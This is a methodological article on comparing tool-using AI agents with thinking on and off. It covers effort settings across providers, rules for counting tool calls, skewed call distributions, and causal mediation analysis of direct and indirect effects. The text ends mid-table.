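# Comparing AI agents with thinking on and off when they make different numbers of tool calls

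## What the thinking setting changes in an agent that uses tools

An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop with access to outside programs, called tools, such as a search engine or a code interpreter. Another program, the harness (or scaffold), gives the model the task and a description of each tool. The model replies with text that can include a tool call, which is a single request to one tool in a format the harness recognises. The harness runs the tool, adds the result to the conversation and sends everything back to the model. The loop ends when the model writes an answer instead of a tool call, or when the harness reaches a cap on calls, time or tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes). The full record of one attempt at one task is called a trajectory.

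Many models also have a thinking mode. When it is on, the model writes out reasoning before it acts or answers, usually in a separate block that the harness can hide from the user. When it is off, the model acts or answers directly. Providers also offer a graded setting called reasoning effort. *Exstill* (Wei, 2026) reports that OpenAI's models accept levels from none to max, Anthropic's Claude models accept low to max, and Google's Gemini has a "thinking level". More reasoning costs more and takes longer, but it often improves results. Wei cites Alibaba's Qwen3 4B, a small model that scored 55.9 on graduate-level science questions with thinking on and 41.7 with it off.

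When a model answers an exam question in one reply without tools, turning thinking on or off changes only what the model writes. In an agent, reasoning comes before choices about which tools to call, and each call adds text to the conversation that affects the next choice. The same agent may therefore base its answer on different information with thinking on than with it off.

### One question, followed through the loop

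Suppose a user asks how many days passed between the openings of the Sydney Harbour Bridge and the Golden Gate Bridge. The agent has a search engine, a Python interpreter and a planning tool that takes a task and returns a list of steps.

One trajectory might make four tool calls. The first is a planning call, which returns a plan to find both dates and subtract. A search then returns 19 March 1932 for the Sydney Harbour Bridge. A second search returns two dates for the Golden Gate Bridge, because it opened to pedestrians on 27 May 1937 and to cars a day later. Finally, a Python call using the earlier of those two dates gives 1,895 days, and the model answers. Another trajectory might make no tool calls. Both opening dates are well known, so the model may recall them from its training and do the subtraction in its own text, and its answer could still be right.

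Reasoning can enter this process at several points, with different effects. Before the first call, the model may reason about whether it needs to look up the dates, which may determine whether it searches at all. Between calls, reasoning about the two San Francisco dates may lead it to search again or to mention both openings in its answer. Without that reasoning, it may pass Python whichever date came first in the search result. The planning tool may also be a language model with thinking on, while the model in the main loop has it off. The harness may also assign each bridge to a sub-agent, a second copy of the model with its own loop and its own thinking setting. Anthropic suggests low effort for sub-agents in *Effort*, its documentation page for the effort setting, so an agent with "thinking on" may delegate most of its searching to sub-agents that hardly reason.

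A comparison therefore has to specify the model, harness, tools and limits, as well as the thinking setting of every component that has one.

Models also differ in when they reason. Raschka's *Controlling Reasoning Effort in LLMs* describes three behaviours that the company Z.ai trained into its model GLM-5: the model can reason before each response and tool call, it can keep earlier reasoning blocks in the conversation for later use, and users can switch thinking on or off for each request. Claude Sonnet 5.5 has a mode named "between_tools", in which the model responds without thinking first but, as the name suggests, can reason once tool results start to arrive. This mode is a fair substitute for "off" on a single exam question, but it may not be in an agent that makes twenty calls. Anthropic also notes that even with thinking on, the model can skip reasoning at any effort level when a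 request only processes a tool result.

### How providers build the setting

Qwen3 has the simplest switch. When a user turns thinking off, the software that formats the conversation places an empty reasoning block at the start of the model's reply. The model then goes straight to the answer because Alibaba trained it on a mixture of examples with reasoning and examples with an empty block. Users can also set a thinking budget. When the reasoning reaches that number of tokens, the software interrupts it, inserts an instruction to stop thinking and lets the model finish. According to Raschka, Alibaba did not train the model for such interruptions; the ability emerged from the mixed training. Both controls act directly only on the reasoning text, so any change in the number of tool calls when thinking is off is a side effect.

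OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes three reasoning levels for these open-weight models, none of which is "off". A user selects a level by writing a phrase such as "Reasoning: low" into the system prompt, the standing instructions at the head of a conversation. The phrase works only because OpenAI trained the models to respond to it, so it would not have the same effect in another model's prompt. OpenAI has not published how it did this. Raschka thinks the company probably combined example answers of different lengths with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results and can reduce the reward for long replies. Inkling, a model from Thinking Machines Lab, takes a number between 0 and 1 instead of a word, and its training penalized each token more heavily when the number was low.

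The effort setting in Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 also affects how the model uses tools. *Kimi K3* (2026) reports that the developers applied reinforcement learning at several effort levels, and Raschka describes the method. The developers estimated a token budget for each training problem. On a simple task with a checkable answer, a correct response would normally receive a reward of 1 and a wrong one 0, but any response over budget received −1. Generous budgets produced a max-effort version of the model, and tighter ones produced high- and low-effort versions. The developers did this separately for general tasks, general agents and coding agents, and then combined the nine resulting models into one. In agent tasks, the budget covered the arguments of tool calls as well as reasoning, as Sun, Kwon and colleagues (2026) point out in *What Effort Level Should I Choose?*, so a long Python script used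 up tokens just as a long passage of thought did. Kimi K3 has therefore learned to send less to its tools at low effort. Thinking is always enabled, and Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3 quickstart* lists only low, high and max effort.

Anthropic is the most explicit about tools. Effort on Claude models affects every token of a response, including tool calls and their arguments, and lower effort means "fewer and terser tool calls". At lower effort, the model also tends to combine several operations into one call and to act without first explaining its plan. Anthropic warns that Claude Haiku 5.5 at low effort more often skips searches and checks or stops too early when an agent's prompt is long. In *Choosing a Claude model and effort level in Claude Code*, Hallie (2026) writes that effort in Anthropic's coding agent governs how many files the model reads, how much it verifies and how far it continues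 with a task before returning to the user. A difference in call counts between two effort levels of such a model is therefore an intended effect of the setting.

Requests to Claude models also set thinking and effort in separate fields, which makes it easy to run the wrong comparison. On a model such as Sonnet 5, a user can turn thinking off and leave effort at high, which still encourages thorough tool use. Lowering effort from high to low with thinking on is a different experiment, and it is the only one of the two that can be run on Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2, where thinking is always on.

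This split may explain a result from Sun and colleagues. They tested Claude Sonnet 5 on AIME, an American mathematics contest for high-school students, at settings they labelled none, low, medium, high and xhigh. They disabled thinking for "none", and for the others they left it on and set the effort level. The model got 79.7% right at none and only 72.3% at low, which looks odd if none is the lowest setting. But Sun and colleagues mention no effort level for the runs without thinking, and Sonnet 5 runs at high effort when a request doesn't specify a level. If they left the level unset, they compared high effort without thinking to low effort with it, which makes the higher score at none much less surprising.

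### Off is not always off, and on is not always on

A model can reason without a reasoning block. *Disable “Thinking,” Still Get Thousands of Tokens* (Marie, 2026) examines "Instruct" models, which developers market as giving direct answers. On AIME, a later Instruct release of Qwen3 4B scored nearly 30 percentage points higher than the first version with thinking switched off. The later release wrote thousands of tokens of self-questioning and partial attempts in its visible reply before it answered. Marie found the same behavior in several other recent Instruct models, to very different degrees, and concluded that their accuracies mean little without token counts. An agent has even more room to reason this way because it can write ordinary text around every tool call. Anyone who wants a non-thinking baseline should check the content and length of that text before treating the agent as non-thinking.

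A thinking setting may produce very little thinking. *BiasTrace* (2026) includes runs of gpt-oss-120b at low and medium effort on short questions about social bias. The reasoning averaged 24 tokens at low effort and 86 at medium. The median at low effort was zero, so the model wrote no reasoning in at least half of those runs. Harder tasks would surely produce more, but in agent work too, a large difference in the setting can have almost no effect on how much a model thinks. *A Controlled Study of Models, Skills, Feedback, and Curriculum in Agentic Robotics* (2026) gave Claude Opus 5 a thinking budget of 32,000 tokens per request in one condition and 4,000 in another. The model used a median of 420 tokens per turn under the large budget and 387 under the small one. The researchers sensibly treated the conditions as repeated samples of one model instead of different amounts of reasoning.

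If a request leaves out the thinking setting, the model uses its default, which varies by model. In *The Price of Thinking*, Moon (2026) checked the defaults of several models in July 2026. Responses from GPT-5.6 models confirmed that they ran at medium effort. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 4.8 both defaulted to high effort, but thinking was on for Sonnet and off for Opus. Sonnet's thinking was "adaptive", meaning that the model varies how much it reasons. A test of those two models at default settings would therefore have compared a run with thinking to one without, and the code would not have shown the difference.

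The responses may not show the thinking setting either. When Moon sent Sonnet 5 a simple request without specifying an effort level, the reply had no thinking block and reported zero thinking tokens. That could mean that thinking was disabled or that the model was free to think and didn't. Even at explicit high effort on AIME problems, nine of 150 calls to Sonnet 5 did not report any reasoning. A reasoning block shows that the model reasoned on that call, but its absence is weak evidence about the setting, so the log has to include the request itself.

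The same level name can mean different amounts of thinking on different models. On Z.ai's GLM-5.2, "high" is the lowest level at which the model reasons, while the GPT-5.6 models have low and medium beneath it. Sun and colleagues caution that different developers also use different training methods for levels with the same name. Anthropic likewise warns that a level on Sonnet 5.5 does not produce the same amount of thinking as that level on Sonnet 5. Comparing low with high on one model therefore tests a different change from the same comparison on another, and averaging the two results would be a mistake.

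### Two accuracies and two call counts

Tools can also change how much thinking improves an agent's score. On the 2025 AIME problems, OpenAI reports that gpt-oss-120b without tools rose from 50.4% at low reasoning effort to 92.5% at high, a gain of 42 points. With tools it rose from 72.9% to 97.9%, a gain of 25. The second gain is smaller partly because a model that starts at 72.9% cannot gain 42 points. But at low effort the tools alone added more than 22 points, so they evidently provided some of the improvement that longer reasoning provides without them.

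Suppose an agent solves 70% of its tasks with thinking on, averaging three tool calls, and 60% with thinking off, averaging eight. These figures are invented, but the direction is realistic. On tasks that GPT-5.6-luna solved at every setting, Sun and colleagues found that it went through the loop 21.5 times per task with reasoning disabled and 5.4 times at low effort. Several explanations would fit the accuracies and call counts in the invented example. The reasoning may have improved the answers directly, or it may have led to better searches, so that three calls returned more useful information than eight. The longer trajectories without thinking may have hit a cap more often, so that some of the failures were attempts the harness cut short. The model may have been designed to use tools more or less readily depending on the setting, regardless of what the reasoning contained. The ten-point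 difference may also be due to chance, in which case a second pair of runs would give a different gap.

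## Measuring how tool use differs between the two runs

In that invented example, the agent averages three tool calls with thinking on and eight with it off. Two people counting from the same logs could easily disagree about both numbers. Suppose the agent with the bridge question calls its planning tool and then sends both searches in one reply. Its next reply contains a Python call with a misspelled argument, which the harness rejects, so the model sends a corrected version. It then repeats the Golden Gate search word for word and answers. The model has issued six tool calls, of which five ran and only four could have returned anything new. The harness also called the model six times, getting five replies with tool calls and one with the answer.

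Any of these counts is defensible, but thinking may change one without changing another. For instance, a model that reasons before it acts might make fewer malformed calls but look up the same things. Whoever runs the comparison should therefore choose the counting rules before seeing any results and apply them to both runs.

### What counts as a call

The simplest approach is to count every request the model issues as one call, and to log enough about each call to compute the other counts later. The log needs to include the tool's name, the arguments, whether the call ran, its result, which model reply it belonged to, and whether the main model or a sub-agent issued it.

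Failed calls stay in the total, since they use up tokens and bring the attempt closer to its cap. The log should still separate calls that the harness rejected from calls that ran and returned an error. A test command that reports three broken tests is not a failed call. Rejections are usually rare. In *Claw-Eval*, a benchmark of everyday agent work such as handling email and calendars, Ye, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that their harness rejected 3.3% of the calls that 14 models made. A fault in the harness can cause many more failures. Zeng, Lu and colleagues (2026), who traced full trajectories to find unnecessary tokens in *How Do AI Agents Waste Your Money?*, found that one harness offered the model a timeout value that its own software then refused, so the model had to repeat the call. Three harnesses opened the shell in the wrong Python environment, which led to import errors and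 repeated retries on many tasks. Retries like these inflate the call count for reasons that have little to do with thinking.

Repeated calls are harder to define. Zeng and colleagues use the term "Duplicate-Fetch" for a call that retrieves information the agent already has and that hasn't changed, such as a second reading of the same file. They had a language model read each trajectory and mark the duplicates. A call can have the same arguments as an earlier one without being a duplicate, because running the same tests again after editing the code returns something new. A simpler rule is to flag a call when its tool and arguments match an earlier call and the agent has changed nothing in between. This rule misses reworded searches, but it treats both runs alike. The total also includes repeated calls, and the number of distinct calls is reported beside it.

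Each parallel tool call counts separately, so two searches in one reply are two tool calls but only one model call. A model call, which many researchers call a turn, is when the harness sends the conversation to the model and gets a reply. Both numbers are worth reporting. Tool calls are the better guide to how much information the agent gathered, while model calls are closer to what the run cost, because the harness normally resends the whole conversation with each call.

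If an agent has sub-agents, counting only the calls in the main loop can badly understate tool use. When the main model hands a job to a sub-agent, that counts as one call, even if the sub-agent then runs thirty searches. The log should list the handover and the searches separately, and the total should include only calls to actual tools. The log should also keep the two levels separate, because on one benchmark in *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?* (Żywot, Chen and colleagues, 2026), thinking in the main model reduced tool calls, while thinking in sub-agents slightly increased them.

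These records can come from the model's requests or from the services it uses. Zeng and colleagues put a small program between the harness and the model provider, which labelled every request with its task and trial and stored the reply, its tool calls and its token usage. This worked with several harnesses without changing their prompts or control loops. Ye and colleagues also had each simulated service, such as the email system, log the requests it received. The two kinds of log can differ even when both are correct. If the model writes one Python script that fetches fifty records one at a time, the first log contains one tool call and the service's log contains fifty requests.

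The amount of work in a tool call varies. Claude models tend to combine operations at lower effort, so a fall from ten calls to six may mean that the agent did less work or that it did the same work in fewer calls. Counting the tokens in the arguments and results helps to distinguish these cases.

### Separate totals for search, code and planning

A search brings in outside information, a code call computes or changes something, and a planning call returns advice on what to do next. The total number of calls doesn't show when an agent replaces one type with another. If thinking lets the agent drop two planning calls and it makes two more searches, the total stays the same, but the agent has more evidence for its answer.

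A tool's name does not always show the type of call. The built-in tools in Ye and colleagues' benchmark include a web search and a separate shell for running commands, but a model can also download a web page from a shell. Some coding agents have only a shell, so every file read, test run and edit appears in the log as the same kind of call. In such cases the type has to come from the command itself. Simple rules can sort most commands, and someone should check a sample from both runs by hand.

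### When a call is only reasoning

Some tools, such as Anthropic's "think" tool, exist to let the model reason. The model writes a thought as the argument of the call, and the harness keeps the thought in the conversation without fetching or changing anything. Anthropic tested the tool with Claude 3.7 Sonnet to let the model stop during a long chain of calls and check whether it had the information it needed. The tool is also part of the standard environment of τ-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer service, so a model run on that benchmark with thinking off may still be able to reason through the tool.

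If the agent has a think tool, turning thinking off can lead it to reason through tool calls, which raises the call count. An agent that makes four searches with thinking on might make the same four searches plus five think calls with it off. The totals would then be four and nine, although both runs gathered the same information. This also weakens the accuracy comparison, because the run with thinking off still includes a good deal of reasoning.

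On τ-bench's airline tasks, Anthropic found that the think tool without special instructions performed similarly to extended thinking, the company's name for thinking mode. With a prompt that gave examples of how to reason about the airline's rules, the tool had a success rate of 0.570, compared with 0.370 for a baseline with neither the tool nor extended thinking. None of the four configurations tested combined the tool with extended thinking, so the results do not show how much thinking mode adds when the tool is already there, and it could be very little.

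The cleanest solution is to remove the think tool from both runs. This should do little harm with current Claude models, because Anthropic has added a note recommending extended thinking over the tool in most cases. If the benchmark requires the tool, think calls should go in a separate column and not count toward the total.

For other tools, it helps to ask whether the result contains anything not already in the model's conversation. If a to-do list only returns the model's own entries, updating it is reasoning. Saving a note is also reasoning, and reading it back is retrieval only if the harness has since dropped the original text from the conversation, as some harnesses do on long tasks. A planning tool that passes the task to a second model belongs in the count because it returns text the first model did not write, even though the plan may contain no outside facts. But a planning tool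 that only formats and returns the model's own plan is effectively a think tool.

This test will miss some reasoning in code calls. A model with a Python interpreter can work through a problem in a script's comments or have the script print its conclusions, and the harness will record this as a successful code call. Only reading some of the scripts will show whether this happens more often with thinking off.

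Reasoning can also move into the ordinary text around the calls. Zeng and colleagues ran Kimi K3 at four thinking levels, from "None" to max. On software tasks and simulated retail customer service, the model wrote about 12 times as many tokens in its visible replies and tool calls at None as at low. It also interpreted tool results in its visible text more often at None than at any other level. Moonshot AI doesn't list a None level for Kimi K3, so that setting may not have turned thinking fully off. Even so, a count of calls alone would not have shown this shift, which is another reason to report the tokens in replies and call arguments alongside the number of calls.

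### Why the mean is not enough

An average can hide a lot about tool use. In an invented example, an agent attempts the same ten tasks with thinking on and with thinking off, and the harness ends any attempt that reaches 30 tool calls.

| | Thinking on | Thinking off |
|---|---|---|
| Calls in each of the ten attempts, in ascending order | 4, 4, 5, 5, 5, 5, 5, 5, 6, 6 | 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 2, 2, 5, 10, 30 |
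| Mean | 5 | 5 |
| Median | 5 | 1.5 |
| Call rate | 100% | 60% |
| Mean when the agent makes any calls | 5 | 8.3 |
| Longest attempt | 6 | 30 |
| Attempts that hit the cap | 0% | 10% |

The mean number of tool calls was similar in the two runs, but the agent used its tools differently. With thinking on, it used them on every task. With thinking off, it answered four of the ten tasks from memory and was still making calls on another when the harness stopped it. A difference in accuracy between the runs would therefore have different explanations on different tasks.

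Each run therefore needs a call rate, a mean, a median, a measure of the upper tail and the share of attempts that hit a cap. With more than a handful of attempts, a good choice for the tail is the 90th percentile, the number of calls that nine in ten attempts do not exceed.

Real distributions can be just as lopsided. When Zeng and colleagues ran Kimi K3 in a harness called OpenHands on a benchmark with many unfamiliar tools, about 10% of the trajectories contained 73% of all the turns. Those trajectories averaged about 24 times as many turns as the rest, and they made the overall mean more than three times what it would have been without them. If thinking made these very long attempts slightly more or less common, the mean would change a lot even if the typical attempt stayed the same.

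Attempts that hit a cap also have counts that are too low. An agent that the harness stopped at 30 calls might have gone on to make 35 or 200, so the non-thinking run's mean in the table is a minimum for what it would have been without the cap. The median is safer because it stays the same however long the capped attempts would have gone on, as long as they make up fewer than half of all attempts.

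Call counts also depend on whether the agent succeeds. *Understanding Software Engineering Agents* (2025) compares the trajectories of three coding agents. RepairAgent averaged 40 steps when it failed and 22 when it succeeded, as one would expect of an agent that keeps trying until it finds a fix or has to stop. OpenHands showed a weaker version of the same pattern, and some of its failures reached the cap of 100 steps. AutoCodeRover averaged about the same number of steps either way. So if turning thinking off leads to more failures, the failures alone may raise the number of calls, and the extra calls would be a result of the lower accuracy instead of its cause. Comparing call counts only on tasks that the agent solved in both runs avoids this problem, although it leaves out most of the hard tasks.

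### How large the differences are

Ye and colleagues give unusually clear figures for both tool calls and success. They ran GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro at low, medium and high reasoning effort on 161 tasks, most of which required the agent to use services such as mail, calendars and customer records. They kept the tasks, tools and harness the same throughout.

| Model and effort | Tool calls per attempt | Output tokens per attempt | Tasks passed on all three attempts |
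|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, low | 12.5 | 2,381 | 57.8% |
| GPT-5.4, medium | 15.1 | 3,631 | 61.5% |
| GPT-5.4, high | 18.1 | 5,518 | 60.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, low | 5.9 | 1,659 | 32.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, medium | 6.2 | 2,014 | 34.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, high | 11.6 | 4,342 | 55.9% |

The last column shows Pass^3, a strict measure that counts a task only if the agent passes it on all three attempts. Each attempt gets a score between 0 and 1 and passes if it scores at least 0.75. A forbidden action, such as emailing someone the task did not authorise the agent to contact, makes the score zero. If the agent takes no forbidden action, it needs about 69% of the credit for completing the task to pass in runs without deliberately injected errors.

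Pass^3 can make a difference look larger than it would on single attempts. An agent that passes any given attempt 80% of the time will pass all three about 51% of the time. Raising its single-attempt rate by 10 points to 90% raises its pass^3 by 22 points to 73%. If every task were equally hard, Gemini's gain of 23.6 points from low to high effort would correspond to a rise from roughly 69% to 82% on single attempts. Tasks vary in difficulty, so this is only a rough guide, but much of the gain may well have been in consistency.

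Gemini gained far more from its extra calls than GPT-5.4 did. GPT-5.4 made 45% more calls at high effort than at low and passed 97 tasks instead of 93. It did slightly better at medium effort than at high, with three fewer calls per attempt. Gemini nearly doubled its calls from low to high effort and passed 90 tasks instead of 52. Almost all of its extra calls and almost all of its improvement came between medium and high.

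The extra calls may have produced Gemini's gain. Ye and colleagues sorted the tasks that their 14 models failed on all three attempts, and found that the most common fault was acting on an assumption without reading the data supplied, which more calls could fix. But Gemini's output tokens also more than doubled between medium and high effort, and it wrote about 15% more of them per call. The agent was looking at more information and thinking more about it, and these figures don't show how much each contributed to the gain.

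### Fewer calls, or more

Both models in that test reasoned at every level, and both made more calls as effort rose. Comparisons that include a setting with no reasoning can show the opposite, as some of Sun and colleagues' results do. They tested eight models: three versions of GPT-5.6, Claude Sonnet 5 and four open-weight models. Two of their four benchmarks, AIME and a set of graduate-level science questions, need only a single reply. The other two are for agents. Terminal-Bench has 89 command-line tasks, and they used 44 of the problems in SWE-Bench Pro, four from each of 11 real software projects. For each model and benchmark, they changed the effort level and kept the tasks, prompts and harness the same. They ran each agent task once per level.

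They measured trajectory length in model calls. On SWE-Bench Pro, this should be close to the number of tool calls for five of the eight models, because the harness required exactly one block of shell commands in each reply, though a block can contain several commands. On Terminal-Bench, the agent sends batches of keystrokes, so the number of model calls is a rougher measure of how much it did.

Sun and colleagues compared lengths only on tasks that a model solved at every level, so the difference can't come from one level having more long failures than another. GPT-5.6-luna's fall from 21.5 model calls with reasoning disabled to 5.4 at low effort, mentioned earlier, comes from these tasks. The run without reasoning also cost 4.58 times as much, because the model processed its growing conversation many more times. GPT-5.6-sol instead made more calls at higher effort, going from 14.7 at low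 to 28.4 at xhigh on SWE-Bench Pro, partly because it checked its work more and looked for an existing fix more often.

These averages come from a fairly small number of easy tasks. On a second version of SWE-Bench Pro, which the researchers modified to block access to existing fixes, each model solved only 10 to 20 of the 44 tasks at every level. A fourfold difference like luna's is still hard to attribute to chance, but the exact ratio could be quite different on harder tasks.

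Reasoning could explain both the fall in luna's calls and the rise in sol's if it replaces some tool calls and prompts others. A model that works out which file contains the bug doesn't have to open six others, and one that can do a subtraction in its reasoning doesn't need Python. But reasoning can also lead to more calls, when the model finds that two sources disagree or tests its answer before submitting it. A little reasoning may mostly reduce calls, with further reasoning mostly increasing them. Kimi K3's token use also fell and then rose in Zeng and colleagues' tests. The model used 1.48 million fewer tokens at low effort than at None, then 0.99 million more at high and another 0.80 million more at max.

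That pattern does not reliably predict the result of a particular comparison. The number of turns also depends on the task. On simulated customer service, Kimi K3 took nearly the same number of turns at every effort level but wrote more in each turn as effort increased. On software tasks, it took more turns as effort increased. A customer's request probably leaves less room for extra steps than a software bug, where an agent can always run another test.

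Turning thinking on can also increase tool calls straight away. *Orchestration reliability and failure modes of tool-using LLM agents* (2026) describes tests of agents that answer questions about manufacturing data. On one task, a Claude Sonnet model made 24 tool calls with thinking on and 17 with it off. The extra calls were additional checks, and they did not make its answers more accurate. A Claude Opus model with thinking on used no reasoning tokens in any of its twelve logged attempts, and its call counts stayed the same. The tests are far too small to establish a general effect.

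The two effects can also cancel out. If thinking saves three calls on half of the tasks and adds three on the other half, the two runs will have the same mean and perhaps the same distribution. Only a task-by-task comparison will show the difference, so the log should let readers match each attempt with thinking on to the attempts at the same task with thinking off.

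## Deciding what the comparison is meant to show

A difference in tool calls between the two runs does not necessarily confound the comparison. In statistics, a confounder influences both who gets a treatment and how they do afterwards. If doctors give a new drug mostly to younger patients, age is a confounder, because those patients would have recovered more often anyway. *Confounding and Collapsibility in Causal Inference* (Greenland, Robins and Pearl, 1999) explains confounding through counterfactuals, meaning what would have happened to the same patients without the drug. The comparison goes wrong when the results of the untreated patients are a poor estimate of that.

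If the evaluator chose the thinking setting, tool calls are a mediator, meaning that the setting changes them and they in turn change the result. They can't be a confounder in this sense, because they come after the choice. In the invented example of 70% against 60%, if the tasks and harness were the same and chance played no part, switching thinking on raised accuracy by ten points. This is the total effect. It includes any effect thinking had through the tool calls, so the difference in calls does not bias it. But it does not show how much thinking would add if tool use stayed the same.

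The real confounders are other things that differ between the runs alongside the thinking setting. One prompt might include an instruction to check sources that the other lacks. The evaluator might run one setting in March and the other in May, when the search engine returns different pages, or a tool may have been updated in between. If some attempts crash and the evaluator drops those tasks from only one run, the two runs no longer cover the same tasks. A cap on calls is a confounder if it differs between the runs. If the cap is the same but stops one run more often, it is part of how the setting affects the result.

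An agent's score can depend heavily on its harness. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) cites SWE-bench Pro scores for Claude Opus 4.5 of 45.9% in a standard harness and 55.4% in Claude Code. A gap that large could easily hide an effect of thinking or be mistaken for one.

These differences are also easy to overlook. Żywot and colleagues tested Qwen3 8B with thinking on. It solved 36.7% of 60 AIME problems without tools and 55.0% as the main model in a system with tool-using sub-agents. However, with thinking on, that system made no tool calls on AIME. It also had a structured memory, which stored intermediate results between steps, and when the researchers removed the memory, the score fell back to 36.7%. The 18-point gain could be mistaken for a benefit of the tools, but it almost certainly came from another part of the harness.

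### Total, direct and indirect effects

Statisticians have several definitions of the effect that remains when a mediator stays the same. *Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2013) explains them with a drug that causes headaches. Patients with headaches take aspirin, which may also affect the disease. Someone who wants to know how much the drug helps patients as they actually behave needs the total effect. A doctor deciding whether patients should take aspirin during the treatment needs the drug's effect with aspirin and its effect without aspirin. A manufacturer who plans to remove the headache side effect needs to know how well the drug would work if each patient took only as much aspirin as they would have taken without the drug.

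The same distinctions apply to an agent. For a given task, let t be the thinking setting (1 for on, 0 for off) and m the agent's tool use. Let Y(t, m) be 1 if the agent would solve the task under those conditions and 0 if it would fail. Let M(t) be the tool use the agent would choose under setting t. E[ ] is the average over tasks, so E[Y(1, M(1))] is the accuracy of an ordinary run with thinking on.

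The total effect lets the agent use tools as it likes under each setting:

TE = E[Y(1, M(1))] − E[Y(0, M(0))]

The controlled direct effect fixes tool use at one level m for every task under both settings:

CDE(m) = E[Y(1, m)] − E[Y(0, m)]

*Causal Etiology of the Research of James M. Robins* (2015) traces this definition to a 1986 paper by Robins, an epidemiologist. Each level of tool use has its own controlled direct effect, and the simplest level to impose is none. On GAIA, a benchmark of questions that often need a web search or an attached file, thinking raised Qwen3 8B's score from 4.8% to 8.5% when Żywot and colleagues gave it no tools. When the model could call the tools itself, thinking raised its score from 15.2% to 21.8%. The controlled direct effect at zero tool use was therefore 3.7 points, and the total effect was 6.6 points. The two gains differ by only five of the 165 questions,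 so the difference may be due to chance.

Natural effects let tool use vary from task to task, as it does in practice. The natural direct effect switches thinking on but keeps the tool use that the agent would have chosen on each task with thinking off. The natural indirect effect then leaves thinking on and changes only the tool use:

NDE = E[Y(1, M(0))] − E[Y(0, M(0))]

NIE = E[Y(1, M(1))] − E[Y(1, M(0))]

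Adding these cancels E[Y(1, M(0))] and leaves the total effect. In the invented example, an ordinary pair of runs would give only the 60% and 70% accuracies.

| | Tool use as with thinking off | Tool use as with thinking on |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking off | 60% | 50% |
| Thinking on | 75% | 70% |

The natural direct effect is 75 − 60 = 15 points, and the natural indirect effect is 70 − 75 = −5 points. Thinking made the agent much better at using the same information, but it also made the agent look up less, which reduced the gain.

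The size of each effect depends on which change comes first, though. Changing the tool use first subtracts 10 points (60% to 50%), and switching thinking on afterwards adds 20 (50% to 70%), which also totals 10. *Clarifying causal mediation analysis* (Nguyen, Schmid and colleagues, 2022) gives both ways of splitting the total. The two splits differ here because thinking helps more when the agent has less information. Pearl measures both effects from the same starting point, here thinking off, which gives 15 and −10. These sum to 5 instead of 10 because Pearl's effects add up to the total only in special cases, such as linear models. Anyone who reports a split should therefore give the formulas.

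### What it takes to estimate them

Estimating the total effect requires little more than a fair pair of runs. As Nguyen and colleagues point out, randomizing the treatment does not identify the other effects, because it leaves the mediator unassigned. Running every task under both settings doesn't solve this. Robins and Greenland (1992) showed in *Identifiability and exchangeability for direct and indirect effects* that direct and indirect effects cannot be separated without special assumptions, even in a crossover trial, where each patient receives both treatments in turn.

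An analyst who fills in the table's missing cells from ordinary logs has to make three kinds of assumption. One is consistency, which means that a given level of tool use has the same effect on the result however it came about. Another is positivity, which means that every level of tool use being compared has some chance of occurring under both settings on every kind of task. Żywot and colleagues' AIME runs violate positivity because the system with thinking on never called a tool, so an analyst cannot learn from its logs what thinking would add when the agent makes three calls.

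The remaining assumption, independence, concerns common causes. *The renoprotective effect of esaxerenone independent of blood pressure lowering*, which analyzes how much of a kidney drug's benefit comes from lowering blood pressure, lists four conditions for natural effects. The first two are that nothing unmeasured influences both treatment and outcome, or both treatment and mediator, and an evaluator who assigns the thinking setting satisfies them automatically. The third is that nothing unmeasured influences both mediator and outcome, which for an agent rules out unrecorded differences in task difficulty. The fourth is that no common cause of mediator and outcome depends on the treatment.

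Agents almost always break that last condition. The thinking setting affects the reasoning that a model writes before its first search. That reasoning shapes the search query, and it also shapes the answer because it stays in the conversation. *Causal Diagrams for Interference* (2014) cites a proof by Avin, Shpitser and Pearl that a variable like this generally makes natural effects impossible to estimate. The agent's loop compounds the problem, because each result prompts more reasoning, which leads to the next call. *Interventional effects for mediation analysis with multiple mediators* (2016) identifies repeated mediators as a case that this problem complicates. Estimates of natural effects from logs alone therefore deserve little trust.

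Evaluators have an advantage over doctors here because they can intervene on tool use directly, for instance by giving the thinking agent the search results that the non-thinking agent found. They still need to describe the intervention exactly. *Direct and Indirect Effects of Sequential Treatments* (2012) makes such a description a condition for a natural direct effect to have any empirical meaning.

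### The same number of calls can hide different tool use

The formulas don't specify what m is. If m is the number of calls, which every log contains, three good searches count the same as one bad search run three times. *Investigating causal mechanisms in randomised controlled trials* discusses the same difficulty in a rehabilitation trial whose mediator was physical activity, classed as low or high. The analysis relies on the assumption that every way of reaching a given activity level has the same effect on how well patients can use their legs, which is at best roughly true.

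The assumption that more tool calls give an agent more information can be badly wrong. Żywot and colleagues describe a GAIA question about a line of dialogue in an online video. With thinking off, the main model made fifteen calls to a video-analysis tool that did not exist, got no information, and ran out of turns. With thinking on, it found the line with one web search.

The same reasoning can lead to different tool calls. *Agent Explorative Policy Optimization for Multimodal Agentic Reasoning* (2026) describes a test in which a model continued 16 times from the same text it had written before its first tool call. A second model grouped the calls by intent, and they fell into more than one group. *ReTool-Video* (2026) reports that, for an agent that answers questions about videos, accuracy followed the share of calls that succeeded more closely than the number of calls.

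Ideally, m should be the information the tools returned, or at least the queries, because comparing agents "at three calls each" does not hold tool use fixed in any useful sense.

### Why sorting attempts by call count fails

People who notice that the two runs make different numbers of tool calls often try to correct for this afterwards. They sort the attempts into those with few calls and those with many, and compare the settings within each group. This can make it look as if there is an effect when there is none.

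Suppose an agent attempts 200 tasks under each setting and solves 80% of the 100 easy tasks and 20% of the 100 hard ones, whether thinking is on or off. But thinking changes how many tool calls it makes. With thinking on, it makes few calls on all the easy tasks and half of the hard ones, and many on the other hard ones. With thinking off, it makes few calls on half of the easy tasks and many on the rest. Within each difficulty level, the tasks that get few calls are no easier than the others.

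| | Thinking on | Thinking off |
|---|---|---|
| Few calls | 100 easy, 50 hard: 90 of 150 solved (60%) | 50 easy: 40 of 50 solved (80%) |
| Many calls | 50 hard: 10 of 50 solved (20%) | 50 easy, 100 hard: 60 of 150 solved (40%) |
| All attempts | 100 of 200 solved (50%) | 100 of 200 solved (50%) |

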